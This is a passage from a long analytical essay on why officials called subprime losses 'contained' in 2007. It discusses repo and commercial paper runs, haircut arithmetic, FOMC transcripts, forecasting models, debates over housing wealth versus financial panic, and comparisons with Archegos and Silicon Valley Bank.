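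Some of the evidence against this argument comes from Gorton's own work. He points out that subprime bonds began to deteriorate in January 2007, seven months before the August panic, and infers that subprime can't be the whole cause. But the bonds got much worse just before the panic. The yield premium on BBB-rated subprime securities, in the index that Gorton and Metrick use, rose from 6.7 percentage points at the end of June to 17.4 at the end of July. That timing is about what one would expect if lenders were reacting to the losses themselves.

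The securities arbitrage programs are a further problem for Gorton's argument. Investors could see no more of these programs' holdings than of the SIVs', yet mostly kept lending to them, so a lack of information was not enough to start a run where a bank had promised to pay. And when investors became better informed in the autumn, they did not return to the programs they had left. The effect of doubt about who held the losses also depended on how large the losses might be. If everyone had been sure that they could not exceed $5 billion in total, few lenders would have cared who held them. Gorton's argument explains why the run spread so widely in August much better than it explains why the run lasted.

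### Haircuts and forced sales

Dudley also noticed that securities dealers had become less willing to finance hedge funds and investment banks. A repo lender can pull back without refusing anyone by asking for a larger haircut, the part of a security's value that it will not lend against. With a 2 percent haircut, a fund that owns 100 of securities can borrow 98 and must supply the other 2 from its own equity. If repo is its only source of loans, the most it can own is:

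securities = equity ÷ haircut

| Haircut | Securities supported by equity of 2 | Securities supported by equity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 |

When the haircut rises from 2 percent to 10 percent, the fund has to sell $80 of its $100 in securities and use the money to cut its debt from $98 to $18. This can happen even if the fund has lost nothing and no borrower has missed a mortgage payment. If the fund has also lost half of its $2 in equity, it can keep only $10 in securities.

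Suppose the sale pushes the price of the securities down by 1 percent, and a second fund also holds 100 of them, with equity of 2 and a haircut that is still 2 percent. The second fund loses 1. Its remaining equity of 1 supports only 50 of securities, so it must sell 49 of its remaining 99. If that sale lowers the price by another 1 percent, the fund loses another 0.5, can support only 25, and must sell 24.5 more. Two small price drops have then forced it to sell nearly three-quarters of its holdings, although its lender never changed the terms.

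A buyer with cash and patience could have stopped this, and would often have done well, since most AAA subprime securities eventually repaid nearly everything. But such a buyer had to know which securities were safe and needed money that nobody could withdraw. Repo lenders were less able to wait. Gorton reports that dealers refused securities as collateral because they believed there would be no market for them if they had to seize and sell them.

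Gorton explains the fall in the price of bonds that had no connection to housing by arguing that funds that needed cash quickly sold whatever they could, including good bonds. In early 2007, AAA bonds backed by car loans paid slightly less than the rate on loans between banks. In the second half of the year they paid an average of 0.23 percentage points above that rate, and in 2008 they paid 2 points above it, with a peak of 5. Bonds backed by credit-card debt and student loans followed much the same path. Gorton and Metrick found that the premiums on such bonds moved with the strain in lending between banks and not with the subprime index. They don't claim that this correlation shows the cause.

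### How much of the repo market was affected

Gorton and Metrick also built an index of haircuts from a dealer's records of nine kinds of collateral. The index was zero in the first half of 2007, averaged 3.9 percent in the second half and 27.2 percent in 2008, and peaked at close to 50 percent. In 2008 the average haircut was under 1 percent for corporate bonds, 9.5 percent for securities backed by car loans, credit cards and student loans, and 68 percent for subprime securities and others that had no market price.

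They illustrate the effect with a hypothetical repo market of $10 trillion. If the average haircut rises from zero to 20 percent, borrowers have to find $2 trillion elsewhere. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies one haircut to the whole market. Their index leaves out Treasury bonds, which lenders still accepted readily, and weights the nine kinds of collateral equally because nobody knows how much borrowing each one supported.

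Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured part of the repo market by combining the repo loans that money market funds reported to the US securities regulator with survey data on securities lenders, institutions that lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive as collateral. In mid-2007, repo loans from these two groups financed $196 billion of asset-backed securities that had no government-backed guarantee. That was only about 4 percent of all such securities, while ABCP financed 23 percent. The 23 percent overstates ABCP's share because about half the assets behind ABCP were loans rather than securities, but even half that figure is about three times the repo share.

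By early 2009 repo lending against these securities had fallen by $182 billion, to almost nothing, but asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) had fallen by $662 billion. ABCP started shrinking in the summer of 2007, whereas this kind of repo kept growing until Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. The haircuts the money market funds applied to such collateral rose only from 3 or 4 percent to between 5 and 7 percent.

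For the lenders they cover, these figures contradict Gorton's 2008 claim that the repo market "almost completely disappeared in August 2007." Money market funds' total repo lending grew from $426 billion in June to $528 billion in September. But the figures exclude the loans that dealers make to each other and to hedge funds, which are the source of the haircuts in the Gorton and Metrick index. In *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018) still call the role of repo runs unsettled for lack of data on amounts. They looked for indirect evidence in the collateral that borrowers brought to the Federal Reserve's emergency programs, and found that the haircut on a type of collateral was related to how likely it was to be used there.

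The disagreement is partly about what to count. Suppose a hedge fund borrows $1 from a dealer, which borrows it from a second dealer, which borrows it from a money market fund. The three loans total $3, but only $1, from the money market fund, came from outside the system. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count $1 because they want to know how much money the system as a whole could lose. Gorton and Metrick prefer to count $3 because a dealer whose lender wants cash today can't instantly get it back from the hedge fund. Their measure is better for judging how many firms a withdrawal could leave short of cash.

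A small total can also be concentrated in a few important firms. Before Bear Stearns collapsed, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup used private securities as collateral for nearly half of what they borrowed from money market funds through repo. Many of the dealers that relied most on such collateral later lost funding and were the heaviest users of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, while most other dealers gained funding. The available evidence suggests that the commercial paper run did more of the damage in 2007 and that repo became a serious danger only in 2008.

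### What a total of direct exposures leaves out

Direct exposure is the amount a holder can lose on the troubled asset itself. Suppose a pension fund and a commercial paper program each own $1 billion of the same AAA mortgage security. Each has a direct exposure of $1 billion, which is what a table of who owns subprime debt would show.

If the price of the security then falls by 10 percent, the pension fund records a loss of $100 million and waits, because it has borrowed nothing and will not need the money for years. The program's lenders, however, can withdraw their money within about 30 days. If they do, and the program sells, other owners who have borrowed may also have to sell. If a bank has promised to support the program, it pays up to $1 billion and takes on the security, to which it had no direct exposure the day before.

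An official would have needed to know who funded each holder and for how long, who else owned the same asset, and who had promised to help the holder to tell the two cases apart. Much of this was impossible to look up in 2007. Many SIVs treated their holdings as trade secrets. As late as 2014, Krishnamurthy and colleagues knew of no data, even among regulators, on the amount of repo lending between dealers and hedge funds.

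## Why officials believed the argument

The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. It released the 2007 transcripts in January 2013, so readers can now compare what Bernanke told Congress that year with what he and his colleagues told each other. There is no comparable record of Paulson's conversations at the Treasury, so the private evidence is mostly about the Federal Reserve.

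### What they told each other

At the FOMC meeting a week before his "contained" testimony, Bernanke estimated that subprime defaults put "on the order of $50 billion" at risk, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 20–21, 2007*. He was puzzled that share prices had reacted to a sum so small compared with the stock market. He still expected housing to stabilize around the middle of the year, partly because foreclosures were highest in the states with the most unemployment, which he took to mean that a strong job market should protect housing. Hatzius later found that unemployment explained almost nothing about foreclosures once he had accounted for house prices.

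David Stockton, who presented the staff's economic forecast, cut expected growth for 2007 by a quarter of a percentage point, to 2.1 percent. He assumed that foreclosures would have only a small effect on house prices and that the trouble would hardly spread to prime loans. He took some comfort from a futures market in house prices, which had fallen only slightly. But he compared himself to a nervous flier who remembers during turbulence that "economies, like planes, really do crash from time to time."

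Mishkin was calmer than he would be eleven months later, and said the media had "overplayed" subprime. Another governor, Randall Kroszner, had early results from a survey of large subprime lenders. Of the borrowers the lenders could track, about 40 percent had moved into a prime loan, 34 percent into a fixed-rate subprime loan and 25 percent into another adjustable-rate one. Kroszner warned that the sample was selective, but still thought the results made the worries look exaggerated. The shares add up to about 100 percent, so the figures seem to cover only borrowers who had refinanced, and could not show how many would be unable to.

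At the last meeting before August, Bernanke said that "significant spillovers have yet to emerge from the housing situation," according to the Hartford Business Journal. Janet Yellen, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, called housing a "600-pound gorilla in the room."

The committee met again on 7 August, two days before BNP Paribas froze its funds. A chart in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 7, 2007 Presentation Materials* showed that the newest subprime loans were becoming delinquent faster than earlier ones had at the same age. Appelbaum (2013), in *Days Before Housing Bust, Fed Doubted Need to Act*, quotes Bernanke calling it "an interesting question" why about $100 billion of credit losses had turned into "multiple trillions of dollars of losses in paper wealth." William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, expected that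 the upset in financial markets would not fundamentally change the real economy. By Thursday he had persuaded his board to support a cut in the rate on emergency loans to banks.

On Friday 10 August the members spoke by telephone. Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York bank, said there was no sign that "the major, more diversified institutions" were short of funding, and that money was flowing to some of them. This became one of the most quoted lines in the transcripts. IBTimes UK's *Transcripts Show Fed Failed to Pick Up Warning Signs of 2007 Recession* includes it among the missed warnings but omits his next sentence, "That, of course, could change quickly," which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 10, 2007*. He was also describing which institutions could borrow that morning, not which could survive large losses.

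By September the staff had looked at whether the banks could cope. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed mentioned a briefing that said five large banks might have to absorb $1 trillion, and judged them well placed to do it. Dudley agreed that, with one or two exceptions, the banks should manage "reasonably well," according to the Federal Reserve's September transcript. But he warned that they would pull back long before they reached the regulatory minimum for capital, and that in a bad case they would have to mark down the buyout loans they could not sell. They would then have more assets and less equity.

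On 11 December Dudley reported much worse news, including a sharp rise in delinquencies on prime mortgages. He also showed a UBS study of how different losses on the underlying mortgages would affect CDOs, which is reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on December 11, 2007*. If subprime pools lost about 11 percent, CDOs made from middle slices would lose around 20 percent and their safest slices almost nothing. If mortgage losses were 50 percent larger, those CDOs would lose three times as much, and their safest slices would lose about half their value. Bernanke opened the same meeting by acknowledging colleagues' objection that banks might now lack capital more than cash.

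Yet that month, according to IBTimes UK, he also said, "I do not expect insolvency or near insolvency among major financial institutions." Bear Stearns collapsed three months later, and Lehman Brothers failed six months after that. When he spoke, the staff still forecast that the economy would avoid a recession, although one was already beginning. Geithner and Yellen had become much gloomier by then. Yellen said she had hoped the turmoil would fade, but that events had "severely shaken that belief."

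### Whether the public statements were sincere

Central bankers have a good reason to sound calmer than they are. If they say that banks may fail, the banks' lenders may withdraw their money and cause those failures. Bernanke and Paulson may therefore have called subprime losses "contained" to stop a panic, rather than as a forecast.

Some officials worried that seeming too concerned about the markets could worsen a panic, according to The Japan Times. Appelbaum reports that in August 2007, after cutting the rate it charged banks, the Federal Reserve got four large banks, including Citigroup, to borrow $500 million in loans that the Fed called symbolic. In his memoir *The Courage to Act* (2015), Bernanke recalls that after Lehman failed in September 2008, he and Paulson were deliberately vague in front of Congress about whether they could have saved it. They feared that admitting they had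 lacked the means would damage confidence and put more pressure on other weak firms.

Bernanke's private remarks in the spring of 2007 were mostly no more pessimistic than his public ones, which suggests that he was not hiding his real opinion.

| Date (2007) | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| March | About $50 billion at risk; housing to stabilize around mid-year | Impact likely to be contained; effect on housing "less clear" |
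| June and July | No significant spillovers from housing yet | Credit losses of $50–100 billion; no significant spillovers so far |
| 7 August | Puzzlement at the scale of market losses | Moderate growth likely to continue |
| 16 and 17 August | "A certain amount of panic" and a possible "downward spiral" | Downside risks to growth "increased appreciably" |

In March, Bernanke was slightly more cautious about housing when he spoke to Congress than when he spoke to his colleagues. In July, he gave the Senate a loss figure at least as high as the one he had used in private.

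The Federal Reserve's public statement of 7 August, *FOMC statement* (2007), also matched the discussion fairly well. It says that credit had tightened for some borrowers and that "the housing correction is ongoing," so Appelbaum is wrong that it did not mention housing.

A real gap between private and public statements opened ten days later. On a call on 16 August, Bernanke spoke of panic and of sound borrowers who could not get financing. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2007), released the next day, acknowledged worse markets and a greater risk to growth, but in much calmer language. By then there was a run that blunter public language could have made worse, which was not the case in March, when Bernanke first used the word "contained" in his testimony.

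The Federal Reserve's actions are also consistent with sincere optimism. As the housing market deteriorated, it approved acquisitions by some of the banks most exposed to subprime, including Citigroup, Bank of America and National City. Officials who privately expected those banks to get into trouble would have had little reason to let them grow. In August, Bernanke wanted to wait to cut the main interest rate until economic data clearly showed that a cut was needed, partly because he did not want to seem to be bailing anyone out.

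The transcripts are not perfectly candid, since participants knew that the public would read them in five years. This could explain some stiffness, but it doesn't explain the optimism well, because someone worried about his reputation in 2013 had more reason to record a warning than to say that subprime problems were overplayed.

The best evidence that officials understated their concerns in public before August is that Bernanke left a major risk out of what he told Congress. Summing up the March discussion, he told his colleagues that several of them had raised "the possibility of the drying up of currently abundant liquidity" and that they generally thought extreme outcomes had become more likely. A week later, he gave Congress roughly the central forecast he believed, but his list of risks omitted a withdrawal of credit from financial markets, the risk that turned out to matter most that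 August. The transcript doesn't show whether he thought it too unlikely to mention or unwise to mention.

Paulson's sincerity is harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from his own memoir, *On the Brink* (2010). He recalls telling President George W. Bush in August 2006 that the country was due for another financial crisis, but he writes that he misread its cause and scale and that his presentation did not mention housing or mortgages. He also says he was simply wrong when he later gave assurances that subprime was contained. His account is weaker evidence than a transcript would be, because an official defending his record would rather admit an honest mistake than a deception. But it is consistent with the optimism that Bernanke and the Federal Reserve's staff showed in private, and Bernanke made a similar admission to *The New Yorker* in late 2008.

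### Models with little room for finance

In September Stockton told the committee how the staff had built its new forecast. He said the staff's economic models were "still rudimentary" in how they treated the links from finance to spending, and that much of what had happened since August did not feed into them directly. The staff therefore adjusted the forecast by hand. The models had tended to predict too much spending in past periods of financial stress, so the staff lowered the forecast, using the average size of that error as a rough guide.

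Correcting a forecast by the average error in past episodes is reasonable, but it can't predict a disaster. Suppose that models overestimated growth by 0, 0, 1 and 1 percentage points in four earlier episodes. The average error is half a point, so the forecaster subtracts that from the new forecast. If the new episode is worse than any of the four, this method will miss most of the damage, however carefully the forecaster applies it.

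The actual adjustment was about that large. Charles Evans of the Chicago Fed said the staff had estimated that financial stress would reduce growth by roughly half a percentage point in the second half of 2007 and another half point in 2008. The staff forecast that new home sales would drop a further 18 percent by the end of the year, but that house prices would fall only 5 percent over two years and unemployment would rise by a few tenths of a point. Stockton admitted that such a soft landing would be "nearly unprecedented."

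The staff also simulated worse outcomes. The Japan Times describes one, which the staff presented as a highly unlikely worst case, in which the stock market fell 10 percent and the economy still did not shrink. (Several people at the meetings used the word "recession" in March, mostly to say that they did not expect one, although the same article says that nobody used it until the summer.) American share prices eventually fell by more than half, but simulating a larger fall would not have fixed the main problem with the exercise. A model of this kind can estimate how much less people spend when their shares or houses lose value. It does not include lenders who refuse to renew commercial paper, so a run cannot occur unless the staff adds one by hand. Evans remarked that in the alternatives he had read over the years, financial trouble usually had a small effect by itself, and the staff then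 added a fall in consumer confidence.

*Seeing Like the Fed* (2017), by the sociologists Neil Fligstein, Jonah Stuart Brundage and Michael Schultz, concludes that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) understood the economy mainly through macroeconomic theory. The theory treated housing as a part of spending, but made it hard to see how foreclosures could affect the securities built on mortgages and, through them, the whole economy. Members also tended to interpret awkward facts favorably. The study combined a close reading of FOMC transcripts with topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together.

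Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay (2015) found in *What Were They Thinking?* that Federal Reserve officials knew about many of the dangers, including a possible housing bubble and the growth of complex securities. In their account, officials did not act because they trusted the Federal Reserve to clean up after a crash, and because its meetings followed a routine of prepared remarks that left little room to pursue concerns.

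At the September meeting, Dudley accurately described how subprime losses had frightened buyers of commercial paper and how the trouble had then spread to the banks. Stockton spoke next and translated all of this into a modest reduction in forecast growth. Officials heard both presentations but had no method for calculating how much the problems Dudley described should change Stockton's forecast.

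Poor models therefore explain the forecasts well, but they only partly explain Bernanke's own beliefs. He had made his academic name by showing how bank failures deepened the Depression. Once markets began to freeze, he did not need a model to see why. On 10 August he told his colleagues that nobody knew what subprime assets were worth, "and so there's a general freeze-up."

### What they could not see

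Officials also lacked information. In March Fisher asked about Alt-A mortgages, the category just above subprime. By his figures, they made up about 20 percent of home-purchase lending in 2006, roughly the same share as subprime, and 81 percent of them had gone to borrowers with little or no proof of income. Dudley replied that people in the industry could not agree on what an Alt-A loan was. "If you can't define it, it's pretty hard to measure," he said. He saw little evidence of a significant problem and promised to keep looking.

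Officials had less information about institutions other than the insured banks. On 10 August Dennis Lockhart of the Atlanta bank asked whether any European or Japanese institutions were in serious trouble. Geithner had no direct information. Foreign supervisors had not reported a major bank in danger, but he added that this "doesn't mean there isn't one." In September Dudley said everyone had been surprised by how large the commercial paper programs sponsored by some European banks were relative to those banks' capital. He had also seen no figures for how much American banks lent each other for longer than a night, and had to infer the amount from the volume of overnight loans.

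By then Northern Rock, a large British mortgage lender that had borrowed heavily from financial markets, had needed emergency help from the Bank of England. Karen Johnson, who ran the Federal Reserve's international forecast, said that five days earlier she would not have thought to mention Northern Rock. She added that Spanish banks and the Spanish mortgage market were possible places to look for other hidden problems.

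This ignorance explains why officials could not say where the losses were, but not why they expected things to turn out well. Someone who doesn't know how much a group of banks has promised to pay should allow for a wide range of answers, including very bad ones. But in March, when Alt-A data were missing, Dudley and Kroszner both treated the absence of visible trouble as mildly reassuring. Officials could also have obtained some of the missing facts, since the Federal Reserve supervised Citigroup and could have asked how much commercial paper the company had promised to buy back.

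### Earlier scares

Officials filled the gaps partly with recent history. The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 had wiped out trillions of dollars in share value, far more than anyone expected to lose on subprime, and the recession that followed was mild. Because the economy had withstood that crash, subprime losses of $50 billion or $100 billion did not look dangerous. Bernanke's March comparison with the stock market rests on the same intuition.

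After Dudley showed that subprime loans from 2006 were going bad about as fast as those from 2001, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed said she did not recall "the world as we know it coming to an end" in 2001. Dudley pointed out two differences. The market was several times larger than in 2001, and a weak economy had caused most of the earlier defaults, whereas careless lending and a change in house prices had caused the new ones. The second difference should have been worrying, because it meant subprime borrowers were defaulting at recession rates without a recession.

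In September Stockton used a different precedent. He read out an alarming forecast of financial turmoil and a sharp slowdown, then said his staff had written it in September 1998, after Russia's default and during the near-collapse of a large hedge fund. Six months later the staff was raising its forecasts because growth was so strong. Stockton also reminded the committee that the staff had made the opposite mistake in the summer of 1990 and the autumn of 2000, when it expected slow growth without a recession and a recession came both times.

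Stockton presented the mixed precedents fairly, but some of his listeners seem to have remembered 1998 better than the other episodes. Charles Plosser of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia praised him for reminding them not to discount the economy's resilience, and added that people tend to overestimate how far financial trouble will spread. He mentioned the 1987 stock market crash, after which the Fed soon reversed its interest-rate cuts.

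The dot-com comparison was flawed because most of the losses on technology shares fell on owners who had not borrowed to buy them. Even so, it probably explains Bernanke's confidence in March better than the models or the missing data do, because it made a small loss look harmless before anyone had consulted a model.

### Who saw what coming

Many people had warned of trouble in housing. Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, had argued since at least 2005 that house prices were in a bubble and could fall a long way. In September 2006, Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust would cause a recession and damage lenders.

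Inside the Federal Reserve, Yellen warned most persistently about housing. In March she pointed out that about 40 percent of first-time buyers in 2005 and 2006 had put no money down. In September she described how falling house prices and job losses together could start "a vicious spiral of foreclosures," further weakening housing and household spending (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2013).

Geithner described a similar "dark scenario" in March, in which lenders cut credit to households, fewer people bought homes, prices fell further and the economy slowed. He thought its probability was small but rising. He and Yellen were both right about housing, and both described a spiral that works through households and their spending. In Yellen's spiral, families lose their homes over many months, but the buyers of commercial paper left within weeks, while employment and output still looked healthy.

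Far fewer people foresaw a run by lenders. The clearest warning was *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, a paper that Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, presented at the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in 2005. Rajan argued that fund managers and bankers had strong incentives to take risks that earned a little extra in most years and caused large losses in a few. Banks might then be unable to supply cash when markets needed it, and if nobody knew which banks had the losses, lending between them could freeze. He did not name subprime mortgages as the cause. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was among the audience members who sharply criticized the paper.

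At the March meeting, Kevin Warsh, a Federal Reserve governor who had worked at Morgan Stanley, tried to imagine how trouble in subprime could lead to a credit crunch. He said financial firms had once mostly chosen between creating loans, selling them on and holding them, but many now did all three because they assumed they could sell whatever they no longer wanted. If markets became volatile, they might be unable to sell. As an example, he cited a company buyout in which three foreign institutions had each invested $1 billion for a very small fee and agreed to hold their stakes for at least a year. If firms became uncomfortable with such commitments, he said, there could be "a rapid turn to risk aversion."

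Warsh described the right kind of mechanism but thought an orderly outcome was more likely, and he did not mention commercial paper or the promises behind it. Yellen also said in March that a sharp retreat by lenders might "conceivably" threaten financial stability, and like Warsh, she used private equity as her example.

Reading only the passages that came true makes these warnings look better than they were. At the same meeting, Geithner and Mishkin both said that they worried more about weak business investment than about housing, and the committee as a whole was still more worried about inflation. Several people in March said between them that house prices might fall, that lax lending went well beyond subprime, and that investors might suddenly stop taking risks, but they mostly raised these as separate concerns. Nobody at the meeting asked how much short-term debt depended on mortgage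 securities, or which banks would have to pay if investors stopped buying that debt.

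## Which mistake mattered most

By the autumn of 2008, officials had been wrong about several things. House prices and mortgage losses were worse than they had forecast, the firms taking the losses had little equity, and short-term lenders had withdrawn. Economists still disagree about which error contributed most to the failed forecast. One way to compare them is to correct one error, leave the others in place, and ask whether "contained" would still have sounded reasonable.

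### Triggers and vulnerabilities

In testimony to the FCIC in September 2010, Bernanke (2010) distinguished the triggers of the crisis, the events that set it off, from the vulnerabilities, the structural weaknesses that spread and amplified the shock. He called subprime losses the most prominent trigger, and counted short-term funding, leverage, poor risk management and gaps in regulation among the vulnerabilities. If he is right, officials were roughly right that subprime was small, but wrong to expect its effect to be small too.

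One of his examples is IKB, a medium-sized German bank that had to be rescued on 30 July 2007. A vehicle it sponsored, Rhineland, could no longer sell new commercial paper in the United States. None of Rhineland's securities was in default, and only some were related to subprime. He describes another trigger from June 2007, when investors abruptly stopped funding loans to risky companies. The likely losses on those loans were also too small to threaten the financial system by themselves.

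Bernanke's best-known evidence is a comparison with the dot-com crash. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012), he wrote that the crash destroyed more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, and that the fall in house prices had by then destroyed nearly $7 trillion. Yet the dot-com crash led to a short, mild recession and no major financial instability. His main explanation, close to the one Hatzius had given in 2007, is that many kinds of investors bore the losses on stocks, while mortgage losses fell heavily on leveraged firms.

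Bernanke adds that much of the fall in house prices came after September 2008, so it was probably more a result of the crisis than a cause. In a footnote to his 2010 testimony, he makes the same point about subprime losses, which he says "would not have been nearly so great" without the damage to the economy. The crisis itself therefore caused part of the gap between the 2007 loss estimates and the actual losses.

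The evidence on leverage is less clear. Bernanke concedes that traditional measures show no large increase across the financial sector, and that equity rose slightly relative to assets at large American bank holding companies between 2001 and 2006. He answers that the quality of the equity declined and that derivatives contain leverage that balance sheets don't show. He may well be right, but an official who checked the usual ratio in 2006 would have found it reassuring. The growth of short-term funding was easier to see, since the repo debts of American brokers had grown two and a half times in four years.

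It is also easy to find vulnerabilities after a crisis. If the same system had survived, few people would have gone looking for them.

Bernanke tried a more formal test in *The Real Effects of the Financial Crisis*, a 2018 paper for the Brookings Institution. He built separate measures of stress in housing, bank funding and other markets, and compared how well they predicted economic data. He concluded that household debt probably contributed to the start of the recession and the slow recovery, but that the recession's unusual severity came mainly from the panic in funding and securitization markets. But investors also sell when they expect a recession, so market stress can predict a fall in output without causing it.

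### Lost housing wealth and household debt

Dean Baker, an economist who had warned of a housing bubble years before it burst, thought the dot-com comparison was an excuse. In a post for CEPR (2012), the think tank he co-founded, he argued that the loss of housing wealth was enough to explain the slump. (He has Bernanke putting both losses at $10 trillion, which is not what the speech says.)

He argued that people cut their spending by 3 to 4 cents for each dollar they lose on shares, but by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar they lose on housing. Applying those rates to Bernanke's figures gives:

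| | Dot-com shares | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper wealth lost | $8 trillion | $7 trillion |
| Cut in spending per dollar lost | 3–4 cents | 5–7 cents |
| Implied cut in annual spending | $240–320 billion | $350–490 billion |
| Share of GDP in 2000 and 2007 | 2.3–3.1% | 2.4–3.4% |

The two cuts are nearly the same as a share of GDP. The housing loss does considerably more damage in dollars, but the economy was about 40 percent larger in 2007 than in 2000. This part of Baker's reply therefore does little to explain why the recessions were so different.

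Baker's other points are stronger. At its peak, the housing bubble had raised homebuilding above its trend by 2 or 3 percent of GDP, while the stock bubble had added no more than 1 or 2 percent of GDP in investment. Shares had also recovered more than half of their losses by March 2004, whereas housing wealth was still falling in 2012. Baker does not accept, however, that the dot-com crash was harmless. The recession officially ended in November 2001, but the economy did not start to create jobs again until September 2003.

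He estimated that the housing bust had left annual demand $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion too low in 2012. Lost homebuilding accounted for $600 billion, lower consumer spending for $400 billion to $500 billion, and commercial property and state and local budgets for the rest. He then looked for demand that was still missing because of the financial crisis, but business investment in equipment was almost back to its old share of GDP, and consumers were spending an unusually large part of their income.

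Baker's question is a good one to ask about 2012, but it is less useful for explaining 2008. Credit markets had been working again for some time when he asked it, so a panic could have caused the plunge and still had little effect on investment in 2012. He also attributes all the lost construction and housing wealth to the bubble, though the panic caused some of both losses.

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, in *House of Debt* (2014), also treat leverage as central, but they put more weight on what homeowners owed. Suppose two families each own a $200,000 house, one with a $160,000 mortgage and the other with none. If prices fall 20 percent, both lose $40,000, but the family with the mortgage has lost all its home equity. Families like that one tend to have few other savings, so they cut their spending most. With Kamalesh Rao, Mian and Sufi compared spending across American ZIP codes and found that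 people cut it by an average of 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth lost, and by more where they were poorer or more indebted.

### A mistake about house prices

A simpler diagnosis is that officials got house prices wrong and their other mistakes followed from that. Gerardi and colleagues found that mortgage models would have predicted a large rise in foreclosures if given the actual path of prices. Bernanke's July 2007 rule of thumb also supports this diagnosis. He said that people spend four to nine cents less for each dollar of home value they lose. For a $7 trillion loss, that implies a drop in spending of $280 billion to $630 billion a year, or about 2 to 4 percent of GDP. With the right house prices, he could have forecast a recession without anticipating a run.

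Even for someone who understood the funding, a forecast of the damage could depend heavily on house prices. Charles Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, is an example. By October 2007, he had described in *Not (Yet) a 'Minsky Moment'* (Calomiris 2007) how some banks financed top CDO slices with commercial paper, with equity equal to only a tenth of what they borrowed. He also expected more bad surprises from prime mortgages. Yet he thought the damage would probably be limited. The first of his eight reasons was that house prices might not be falling as much as some economists said. He had no doubt that consumers would suffer severely if prices fell by 50 percent, and he thought a major credit crunch could follow.

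In the year to June 2007, the government's OFHEO index rose 3.2 percent, while the Case-Shiller index fell by the same amount. Calomiris preferred the OFHEO index because Case-Shiller fully covered only states with about a tenth of the country's owner-occupied houses, but the OFHEO index left out homes with subprime mortgages.

This diagnosis does not easily explain August 2007, when buyers of commercial paper ran even though national house prices had barely moved on either index. The buyers certainly feared what falling prices would do, but an official with a perfect forecast of prices would still not have known that $1.2 trillion of paper was due within weeks, or which banks had promised to buy it.

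### Evidence that could separate them

The timing of the recession partly supports each side. Homebuilding had been shrinking since 2006, and the recession began four months after the run on commercial paper. Unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in December 2007 to only 6.1 percent in August 2008, the month before Lehman Brothers failed, but reached 10.0 percent by October 2009. Output fell at an annual rate of more than 8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. This slow decline and sudden plunge fit the view that lost housing wealth caused an ordinary recession and the panic made it a severe one. But households may take a year or more to react to a loss of wealth, and employers often delay layoffs, so some of the plunge could have happened without the panic.

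Regional data support the household-debt view more directly. In a 2014 study, Mian and Sufi found that counties with the largest housing losses lost the most jobs in restaurants and shops, which depend on local customers. Job losses in industries that sell across the country were not concentrated in those counties. A fall in local spending would produce roughly this pattern.

However, comparing counties can't show how much of the national recession housing caused. Suppose jobs fall 8 percent in a county where house prices collapsed and 5 percent in one where they didn't. The comparison would count only the 3-point difference as the effect of housing. The 5 points common to both could come from a nationwide panic or from weaker sales to customers in the first county, and the comparison leaves them out either way.

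Evidence on firms has the same limitation but supports the panic explanation. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich (2014) found that businesses whose pre-crisis lenders got into trouble had more difficulty getting loans and cut more jobs than businesses whose lenders were healthy. In his sample, the loss of credit explains between a third and a half of the jobs lost at small and medium-sized firms in the year after Lehman's failure.

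Lost housing wealth probably made some recession likely, and the panic probably made it much deeper. Ignoring how leveraged firms funded themselves was the worst mistake behind the claim that the financial system would escape serious harm, because the harm began before house prices had fallen far. The mistake about house prices was nearly as bad for the claim about the economy, since correcting it alone would have changed the forecast from moderate growth to recession.

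### Two shocks with known losses

Since 2008, some large losses have stayed contained and some small ones have spread, as would be expected if funding and leverage matter more than the size of the first loss.

Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, used money from several large banks to bet on a handful of companies' shares. In March 2021 some of those shares fell, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more collateral, and the banks sold what they held. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. Most of the losses were public within weeks. No other large firm failed that spring, and no government had to step in.

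Silicon Valley Bank announced a much smaller loss on 8 March 2023. It had sold $21 billion of bonds for $1.8 billion less than it paid, because interest rates had risen. Nearly all its bonds were Treasury securities or had government backing, so a forecast of credit losses on them would have been about zero. But more than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, and its remaining bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its equity. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and Signature Bank two days later. First Republic failed on 1 May.

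The loss at Archegos was more than five times as large. The banks that bore it had enough equity to absorb it and could quickly sell the collateral, which was mostly shares in large listed companies. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could withdraw their money within hours, and depositors elsewhere had reason to worry because many other banks owned similar bonds. Public support makes the 2023 case harder to interpret. The government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans against the face value of their bonds, even though their market price had fallen. The economy kept growing, but nobody knows what would have happened without this help.

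Archegos also looks less contained over a longer period. It was one of several scandals that made clients lose trust in Credit Suisse, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged an emergency sale of the bank to UBS.

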